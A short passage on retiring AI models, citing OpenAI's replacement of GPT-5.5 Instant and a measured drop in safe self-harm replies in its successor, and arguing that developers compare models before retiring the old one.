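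A cheap model may be built into thousands of products, which makes it hard to withdraw at short notice. But its successor is often better and cheaper. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT after only three months.

A successor can still be worse in some respects. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant avoided unsafe replies 96.7% of the time, while the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that replaced it for paying users did so 90.1% of the time. OpenAI did not see an increase in undesirable responses when it tried the new model with real users, and it planned to investigate the difference. A developer should run this kind of comparison before it retires the old model, while it can still delay the switch. If customers need several months to switch, the developer can apply the new model's text filters to the old one in the meantime.
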